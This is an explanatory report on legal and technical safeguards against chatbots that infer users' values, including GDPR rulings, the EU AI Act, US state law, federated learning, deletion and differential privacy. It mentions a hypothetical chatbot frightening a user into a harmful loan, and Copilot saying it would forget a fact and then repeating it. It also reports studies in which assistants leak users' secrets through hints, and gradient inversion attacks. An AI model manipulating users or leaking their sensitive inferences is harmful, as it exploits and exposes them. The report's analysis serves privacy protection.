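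A 2025 CJEU ruling made the right to an explanation much clearer. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her credit automatically. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's summary of case C-203/22, explains that a company making such an assessment must describe the procedure it actually used, so that the person understands which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

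Suppose a recruiter's software rejected Ruth because of her value profile. The recruiter might have to tell her that her achievement score was the reason and that a slightly higher score would have got her an interview. But as the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen explains, the right to this explanation applies to automated decision-making, meaning decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A chatbot that only advises Ruth probably makes no such decision, since she chooses the job herself.

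A company can still be covered by the rule when someone else makes the final decision. In 2023 the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sold Ruth's achievement rating to recruiters who followed it almost automatically.

### The right to reasonable inferences

In 2019 the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that EU law protects the data used to make an inference better than it protects the inference itself. They read the *YS* and *Nowak* judgments as limiting data protection law mainly to the inputs and the lawfulness of the processing, and leaving it to other laws to address whether an assessment is sound. A rejected visa applicant can appeal and a failed student may be able to ask for a new mark, but Ruth has no comparable procedure for challenging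 a chatbot's assessment of her.

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a right to reasonable inferences. It would cover inferences that harm privacy or reputation, and inferences that are hard to verify but that companies use in important decisions. Before making one, a company would have to justify three things. For Ruth's tradition rating, they would be:

1. Why her data is an acceptable basis for the inference. The company would have to defend using a request for help with an apology to her parents.
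2. Why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose. Advice on two jobs doesn't obviously require a rating of her respect for religious customs.
3. Whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The modest agreement between Gemini's ratings and people's own answers in Yun and colleagues' study would be a poor advertisement.

She could also challenge the inference afterwards. The tradition rating would probably fail the second test, while a rating of how much salary matters to her would pass it.

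An inference could pass all three tests without Ruth's agreement, even if she would have refused it, so the proposal regulates the quality of profiling more than it protects her choice. It would also give regulators the difficult job of deciding which evidence about a person is acceptable. To show that its ratings are accurate, a company would have to compare them with people's own accounts of their values, which means collecting additional sensitive data.

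The GDPR requires data to be accurate and processing to be fair and limited to stated purposes, and some would say this already protects people enough. The court has also strengthened the position of people like Ruth since 2019. C-184/20 and the Meta ruling protect many sensitive conclusions, and C-203/22 gives people a way to contest automated decisions. But none of these rulings would require a company to justify an achievement rating that only its chatbot uses. The gap Wachter and Mittelstadt described has narrowed, and it is widest for values that reveal nothing on the GDPR's list of sensitive data.

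### The bans in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and has banned some uses since February 2025. Three of the banned uses are similar to Ruth's case.

The first ban covers systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer certain facts about them, including their political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. Biometric data, such as facial images, comes from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. Ruth's words aren't biometric data, so a system that infers her religion from a message falls outside the ban. If she spoke to the chatbot, the ban could apply to a system that judged her beliefs from the sound of her voice, but not to one that analyzed a transcript. The ban could also apply to an EEG headband if brain signals count as biometric data, which they probably do.

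The second prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets this ban as limited to biometric data too. An employer may therefore break the rule by detecting stress from the rhythm of someone's typing, but not by looking for it in the content of her messages. A rating of Ruth's values would fall outside the ban for another reason, since a lasting priority isn't an emotion.

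The third ban has no such limit and can apply to text. It forbids subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It might well be illegal for a lender's chatbot to use Ruth's concern for her father to frighten her into a ruinous loan for treatment he didn't need. A trading firm that truthfully described its clean energy investments to her because its software had found that she cared about nature would almost certainly be acting legally. Because the ban covers only harmful manipulation, a company can build and keep a value profile without breaking it.

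A related ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Caring deeply about one's family isn't on that list, though it may make a person easier to exploit.

The Act's lesser duties may matter more to Ruth at work. Many systems that employers use to choose applicants, evaluate staff or assign tasks according to personal traits count as high-risk, whether or not they use biometric data. An employer would have to tell her about such a system and assign people to oversee it. Under an amendment, these duties won't apply until December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

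### The EU's unfinished amendments

That amendment was half of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU technology rules. The other half would change the GDPR and was still before Parliament at the end of 2026.

The change that would have hurt Ruth most was in a leaked draft, which would have given special protection only to data that "directly reveals" something sensitive. According to PYMNTS, the draft expressly excluded conclusions drawn by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction, which would have undone the ruling in C-184/20. Ruth's tradition rating would have become ordinary data. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have kept its special protection, while a political opinion inferred from someone's browsing would have lost it.

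Before publishing its Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Commission dropped the idea of changing which data the GDPR treats as sensitive (Marrache 2025, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposals To Reform Data And AI Laws*). Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), was "quite relieved" (Newman 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

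The published version did try to narrow the definition of personal data. Information would count as personal only for a company that could identify the person. Ruth's chatbot company knows who she is, so it would still have to comply, but a buyer who received her ratings under a code number might not. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council, which represents national governments, agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition instead and add standards for data from which companies have removed direct identifiers.

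Supporters of the reform were disappointed well before that. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes a compromise text from May for deleting three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms. It argues that privacy authorities have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would interpret any new exemptions narrowly.

Critics worry more about a provision the Council kept, which would generally let companies rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data for AI. In *AI*, the campaign group noyb calls this a "digital expropriation" that would put companies' profits ahead of users' rights in almost any product with an AI component. Rudl (2026) is more restrained in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writing that the GDPR's ordinary rules on legitimate interest would remain the legal basis and people would keep their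 right to object. Even on this reading, a company could more easily profile Ruth without asking, and it would be up to her to object.

The Commission's proposal could also make profiles harder to discover. Companies could refuse some access requests if they thought the person was misusing them for purposes other than data protection. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four past cases. In one, Uber drivers used their access rights to find out how the company's software affected their work, and a Dutch court ordered Uber to disclose data to them in 2023. According to the study, drivers would find this harder under the new rules, because Uber could say they were only gathering evidence for a dispute. The wetlands company could give Ruth the same reply if she asked for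 her ratings after it passed her over for promotion.

Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council could begin only after that. By October 2026, its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. By noyb's count in *Ranking*, the center-right European People's Party proposed the most changes that would weaken protection, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left mostly wanted to strengthen it. At the end of 2026, the GDPR's definitions of personal and special category data had not changed.

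### Inferences in US state law

California deals with inferences more directly than any other US state. Its consumer privacy law counts an inference as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, attitudes or similar traits. A profile of someone's values fits that description closely.

In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded in an opinion that consumers can see inferences that a business produced itself, even if the business drew them from public records. The business doesn't have to reveal its algorithm, but if it claims that the inference itself is a trade secret, it has to prove this. The opinion doesn't bind courts, but they usually give such opinions weight.

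If Ruth lived in California, she could therefore ask to see her tradition rating, have it corrected if it was inaccurate, and forbid the company to sell it. Her right to delete it is less certain, because the law lets people delete information that a business collected "from" them, and the company produced this rating itself. The company might delete her messages but keep the rating.

The company also doesn't need Ruth's permission to make the rating. California law treats religious and philosophical beliefs as sensitive information, but as with neural data, people can only limit how businesses use this information. The contents of people's messages also count as sensitive, except when the business is the intended recipient. Ruth addresses her messages to the chatbot, so they aren't covered.

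Most other states with general privacy laws require consent before a business processes sensitive data, often defined as data "revealing" religious beliefs, a health condition or sexual orientation. Many of these laws don't specify whether data reveals a belief if a company has to infer it. Two states have addressed the question:

- Colorado's regulations cover "sensitive data inferences", which a company uses to indicate a person's religious beliefs, health or other listed traits. It needs consent for them, with a narrow exception for people over the age of 13. The purpose must be obvious from the context, and the company must delete the inference within 24 hours, share it with nobody and use it for nothing else.
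- Washington's health privacy law covers health information that companies derive from other data, including with machine learning.

Colorado's exception suits a chatbot well. Without Ruth's consent, the chatbot could infer from her question that a festival mattered to her parents, use this to draft the apology and then delete the inference. It would need her consent to keep a lasting rating. The rule would still cover only the part of her profile that indicates her religion, because Colorado's list doesn't include political opinions or her ratings for wealth, achievement and family.

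### The Federal Trade Commission

The US has no general federal privacy law, so the FTC would have to use its power over deceptive and unfair practices to act against a chatbot company, as it would against a headset maker. If the company had made no promise about profiling, the FTC would have to show that the profiling was unfair. Profiling is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it.

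The FTC has applied this test to the sale of inferences. In December 2024 it accused Gravy Analytics, a location data seller, of unfairly selling inferences drawn from people's movements about their religious views, political activities and medical decisions. The company settled, so no court decided whether the FTC was right. A chatbot company that sold Ruth's tradition rating to advertisers would face a similar accusation. A case against a company that used the rating only to advise her would be much harder to make, because the FTC would have to identify a substantial injury.

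The FTC can make companies delete algorithms as well as the data used to build them. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition algorithms it had built with users' photos without properly obtaining their permission. A similar order could require a company to delete a model it had trained on private chats.

### Regulating the ability to infer

All of these laws apply to data about a person or to a particular use of it. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, argues that regulators should pay attention to what a model can infer. In one example, researchers gave GPT-4 a Reddit post complaining about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where this unusual turn is well known. Before anyone asked, no file recorded the writer's city, so the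 writer had no record to see, correct or delete.

Ogbogu would still extend privacy law to inferred information, but considers this insufficient. Ogbogu would also require companies that deploy large models to test whether the models can infer sensitive traits from ordinary conversations, and to publish risk assessments for independent reviewers to check. This would shift work from users, who can't anticipate what a model will infer, to the companies best placed to find out.

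Inferring someone's traits and understanding what they say are largely the same ability. A model that couldn't tell from Ruth's messages that she worries about her father would give her poor advice, and a model that can tell could probably also rate her benevolence. Nearly every capable chatbot would therefore fail a test that screened for the ability to infer sensitive traits. Regulators could hardly ban them all, and the test wouldn't distinguish companies that profile their users from those that don't.

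How much a model can infer also depends on how much text it has. It might learn little about Ruth from one message but a great deal from five months of them, so a test on isolated posts could badly understate the risk. A fair test would require long conversations from people whose real traits the testers know, and that data is itself sensitive. Rules for companies that deploy models at scale would do little to stop a suspicious relative or manager from running a freely downloadable model on Ruth's messages at home.

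Testing could still be useful as a warning. If testing shows a company that its model can infer religion from a request for an apology, the company can't claim to be surprised when the model does so, and a regulator could require it to explain what it has done to prevent this. The regulator would then have to examine the product itself to find out which conclusions it draws about users, how long it keeps them and who receives them. The GDPR and Colorado's rules on inferences already regulate this conduct by companies.

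## Designs that keep personalization within consent

If the chatbot company wants both Ruth's valid consent and advice that fits her, it could ask her what her values are, show her the values it infers so she can correct them, or keep inferring them without telling her.

| | Ask | Infer and show | Infer silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good for values she can describe | Moderate at first; correction should help | Moderate, and nobody corrects the errors |
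| Effort for Ruth | 8 to 20 minutes for a full questionnaire | Probably more, if she checks the evidence | None |
| Consent | Strongest | Valid only if she agrees before the system infers anything | None |
| Room for steering | Limited, because she knows what the system has | Limited, but the profile itself may sway her | Greatest |

No experiment has compared the three designs on steering, so the last row is based on reasoning. Any accurate profile of Ruth would help someone persuade her, but if she has seen it, she can at least recognize when an argument appeals to one of her priorities.

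The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Most of Yun and colleagues' participants preferred the chart based on their own questionnaire to the one a language model inferred from their chats. But the researchers also had a model answer questions about topics such as wealth in each participant's voice, using either the chats or the questionnaire scores. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 0 to 100%. Answers based on chats averaged 77%, those based on the questionnaire 73%, and those based on random values 51%. The model could also pick up each participant's writing style from the chats, so the chat-based answers may have scored slightly higher because of tone rather than values.

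The closest test of inferring something about people and then showing them the result looked at how they communicate at work. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a model rate 20 employees on a 92-item questionnaire, based on 90 days of their messages and meeting transcripts. The employees first rated themselves, then compared the two sets of ratings alongside quotes from their own conversations. The table shows what they decided in 411 reviews.

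| Decision | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 141 |
| Kept their own rating | 142 |
| Chose a middle ground | 42 |
| Adopted the model's rating | 31 |
| No clear decision | 55 |

When participants disagreed with the model and reached a decision, they kept their own rating about two-thirds of the time. Some of the changes were probably improvements. One participant had said he rarely made people laugh, then changed his rating after seeing examples of his jokes. But the model tended to overrate desirable traits, and people may be less inclined to correct a flattering mistake.

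Shang and colleagues then had a model draft replies for workplace situations. In a blind test, participants' top choice was the reply based on the inferred profile 42.5% of the time, the reply written without personal information 32.5% of the time, and the reply based on their own ratings 25% of the time. Only the inferred profile included examples of the person's behavior, which may explain its advantage. The researchers used the profiles from before the review, so the test didn't measure how much correction helped.

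For a single decision, such as Ruth's choice of job, the chatbot could ask about her priorities. A full questionnaire makes sense only if she wants lasting personalization. If she finds her priorities hard to describe, the chatbot could infer them and show her what it inferred, provided she has agreed to the inference first.

### Collecting values with people's consent

Developers also need data about values to train and test their models, and they can get it from people who agree to take part. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes data collected this way from 1,500 people. They completed a survey about their backgrounds and how they wanted chatbots to behave, then held 8,011 conversations with language models, many on contested topics, and scored the replies. Each score is linked to the participant's pseudonymous profile, so developers can study disagreements instead of averaging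 them out. The US and UK samples matched census figures, but the dataset includes only English-speaking online workers who were willing to discuss such topics with a chatbot for pay.

Interviews let people explain their priorities in their own words. Shang and colleagues mention a project that used interviews to build simulations of more than 1,000 people, and the simulations could reproduce those people's survey answers. A simulation can also answer questions the person was never asked, so consent to the interview should also cover this use.

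People can also donate records they already have. The volunteers in Dash and colleagues' study used their GDPR right of access to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then gave them to the researchers. Donated chats show what people do outside a study, but they can also contain information about others who never agreed to share it. Ruth's chats would include her dispute with her brother over their father's care.

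Questionnaires avoid most of that problem, but their results depend on how people see themselves and interpret the questions. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study thought people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better about themselves. Another wondered whether wanting her country to be "secure and stable" would make her sound like a Republican.

### Processing on the user's own device

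A phone can store Ruth's profile and run a model that uses it, so her messages and ratings don't reach the company. *As We May Search* (2026) notes that Google's Chrome browser and Apple's devices already include small language models that run locally.

Phones can also train a model on their owner's data. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) reports that a small personal add-on to a language model worked as well when trained on an iPhone 17 Pro as when trained on a server. Training on a history of 405 records used about half a battery charge. Energy use grows in proportion to the amount of text, so 810 similar records would use about a full charge. The iPhone allows this training only while the app is open on the screen.

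The protection ends when the phone uses an outside model. If Ruth asks a question that is too hard for the small model, the phone might send the question to a larger model along with her two or three most relevant values, and the company would then learn those values. An app that runs locally may also rely on a remote model. Participants in Shang and colleagues' study processed their messages with an app on their own laptops, but the app used OpenAI's o1, which runs on servers, so at least some of the text presumably left the laptops.

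Local processing also doesn't protect Ruth from a relative who unlocks her phone, or from a local assistant that a company designed to steer her.

### Federated training

Federated training lets a company improve a shared model without collecting people's chats. The company sends the model to many phones, each phone trains it on local data, and the phones send back only the changes in the model's weights. A server combines these changes and sends out the improved model for another round.

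The changes a phone reports to the server can reveal the data behind them. For example, a model might multiply an input by a weight and add a constant. When it trains on one example, the constant changes in proportion to the model's error, and the weight changes in proportion to that error times the input. If Ruth's phone reports a change of 0.2 in the constant and 1.0 in the weight, the server can divide 1.0 by 0.2 and learn that the input was 5, which might be her rating for tradition.

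Real updates combine many examples and contain far more numbers, which makes reconstructing the training data much harder. But *TIGER* (2026) and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) both describe attacks that reconstruct private training data, including text, from updates. Leakage can also build up over several rounds of training.

Federated training also makes it hard to learn how a phone owner's values differ from other people's, because each phone holds only a fragment of the full range of preferences, according to *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026).

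### Deleting derived profiles

Deletion often fails because a private fact can spread from a conversation to a summary, a search index and a profile, as *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows this happening in commercial chatbots. In one test, a user removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked it to forget the fact. Copilot agreed but later mentioned the fact again because it was still in the chat history.

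Ohrimenko's system records which earlier messages the model used for each reply. When a user deletes a message, the system also deletes every reply that used it, every later reply that used one of those, and so on. If the model received every earlier message each time, deleting one would mean deleting all the replies after it, so the system gives the model only the most relevant messages for each reply.

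In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a secret code, let the system save a summary containing it, and deleted the original message. A single question then recovered the code in about two-thirds of cases, compared with none when the system had never seen it. When they also removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted message, they recovered nothing. But their system had a complete record of where each summary came from, and a code is easier to trace than a conclusion about someone's character.

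A value profile could keep similar records. In the Value Faces example, Ruth's benevolence rating of 4.7 combined a 5 from a conversation about her father with a 3 from one about a colleague's lunch. If she deleted the first conversation, a system that had kept both ratings could recalculate the average as 3, while one that had kept only the 4.7 would have to work out a new rating from her remaining chats.

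### Limits on what a model may state or store

A company could let its model use sensitive facts but forbid it to mention them. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InferPriv* with assistants that answered routine messages for fictional users. The assistants' memories contained evidence of a health condition, a religion or money trouble. A second model then guessed the secret from the assistants' replies alone.

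When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash named the user's secret in fewer than 1% of cases. But in 16% to 25% of cases, after subtracting the rate for users without the secret, at least one of five replies gave a second model enough clues to include it among three guesses. For example, an assistant might ask a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies, which suggests diabetes. The instructions still lowered GPT-6.1-Sol's rate, which was 41% without them, and barely affected how well it completed the tasks.

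*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that could sometimes detect from a model's reply that the model had a particular memory, even when the reply didn't discuss it.

Limits on storage are hard to enforce too. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asked, but Dash and colleagues found special category data in 7% of memories and among 54% of participants. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o labeled the memories, and it agreed with human labelers only 74% of the time.

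Harmless records can also become sensitive in combination. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a user who mentions an appointment date in one chat and a booking code in another. A later chat includes a public directory entry linking the code to a counseling program. A filter that checked each record separately as the system saved it would find nothing to block. Across 288 such cases, agents with six different memory systems revealed the full secret during an unrelated task 6% to 14% of the time. The agents used a small model, so the rates may differ for leading chatbots.

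A rule against storing religious beliefs might keep Ruth's missed festival out of her profile, but the system could still work out her attitude to tradition from several records that the rule allows.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that one person's data changes the output of a computation only slightly. A procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data and any set of outputs *O*:

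*Pr[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in O] + δ*

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person can affect the result, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

Suppose 1,000 volunteers are asked whether they rate tradition below their own average, and the true answer is yes for 560 of them. Each phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A phone is therefore three times as likely to send "yes" when the true answer is yes as when it is no. So e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1 and δ is 0.

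The company should expect about 530 yes answers (560 × 3/4 + 440 × 1/4). Because it knows the probabilities, it can work backward from that count to estimate that 560 volunteers rate tradition low. But a "yes" from one volunteer raises the probability that she rates tradition low only from 56% to 79%.

Qi, Wang and Wang applied this method to AI alignment in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026). They trained models to predict the typical answers of groups of people to 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion and gender equality. Before training, they randomly changed some of these answers. For a question with four possible answers, the probability of a change is 3 ÷ (e^ε + 3).

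The most accurate protected model had an average error of 8.9% of the answer scale, slightly better than the 9.2% of a model trained without protection. But it used ε = 16, where the chance of changing an answer is about one in three million. With 1,500 training examples, the method almost certainly changed no answers, so the result isn't evidence that privacy can be protected without losing accuracy. Two other methods had errors of 12.9% and 14.5%, even at much larger values of ε.

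A second test, which compared a model's answers with the opinions of people in different countries, shows the trade-off more clearly:

| Training | Chance of changing an answer (four options) | Similarity to people's opinions (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.686 |
| ε = 1 | 52% | 0.748 |
| ε = 5 | 2% | 0.836 |
| ε = 10 | 0.01% | 0.846 |
| No protection | 0% | 0.843 |

At ε = 1, the model kept about 40% of the improvement from unprotected training. At ε = 5, it kept about 95%, but the privacy guarantee is weak because an observer's odds about the original answer could shift by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148.

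The guarantee also covers each answer separately rather than everything a person contributes. Qi and colleagues explain that the ε values add up when one person contributes several records. For someone who answered all 94 questions, the total would be 94, which is far too high for a useful privacy guarantee.

Even a strong privacy guarantee covering all of a person's data wouldn't stop a chatbot from profiling Ruth. It limits what the shared model reveals about her contribution to the training data. The model could still learn from other people's data that people who skip religious festivals often rate tradition low. When Ruth later asks for help with an apology, the chatbot can apply that pattern to her message, which wasn't part of the protected data. Adding noise to her own profile would hide her values but also make the advice fit her less well.

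### Whether seeing a profile could change a person

Showing people their profiles might discourage them from changing their values or persuade them to accept an inaccurate profile. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) points out that Spotify assigns its users a "listening personality", and that such labels can shape how people see themselves. It also argues that people sometimes need parts of their past to fade before they can form a new account of who they are.

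Yun and colleagues raise a similar worry about passing moods. A chatbot that someone first uses during exams could record her stress as a lasting trait, and she might come to believe it. They think the risk is greatest for people in transition, such as teenagers or adults choosing a career. Memory systems may make this worse because, according to *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), they tend to keep old entries. Ruth's low rating for tradition could therefore remain on record after the bad month that produced it.

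Defenders of visible profiles can reply that a profile can still do harm when it is hidden. A chatbot that silently rated Ruth low on tradition would keep giving her advice that fit the rating, and she would have no chance to object. This is a good argument against silent inference, but asking Ruth about her values avoids both problems, because the system then has no inferred profile to show or hide.

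A company that shows people their inferred profiles can make those profiles less persuasive. Yun and colleagues suggest first asking for the person's own view, then showing the evidence for and against each conclusion and how uncertain it is. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted memories to expire and recent memories to be kept separate from long-term ones. Both features would also help people leave an old profile behind.

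Shang and colleagues' results offer some support for asking first, because their participants rated themselves before seeing the model's ratings and usually defended their own view. Nobody has tested whether people would defend their own account of their values as firmly. Values may be harder to check against a few quotes than how often someone makes jokes.
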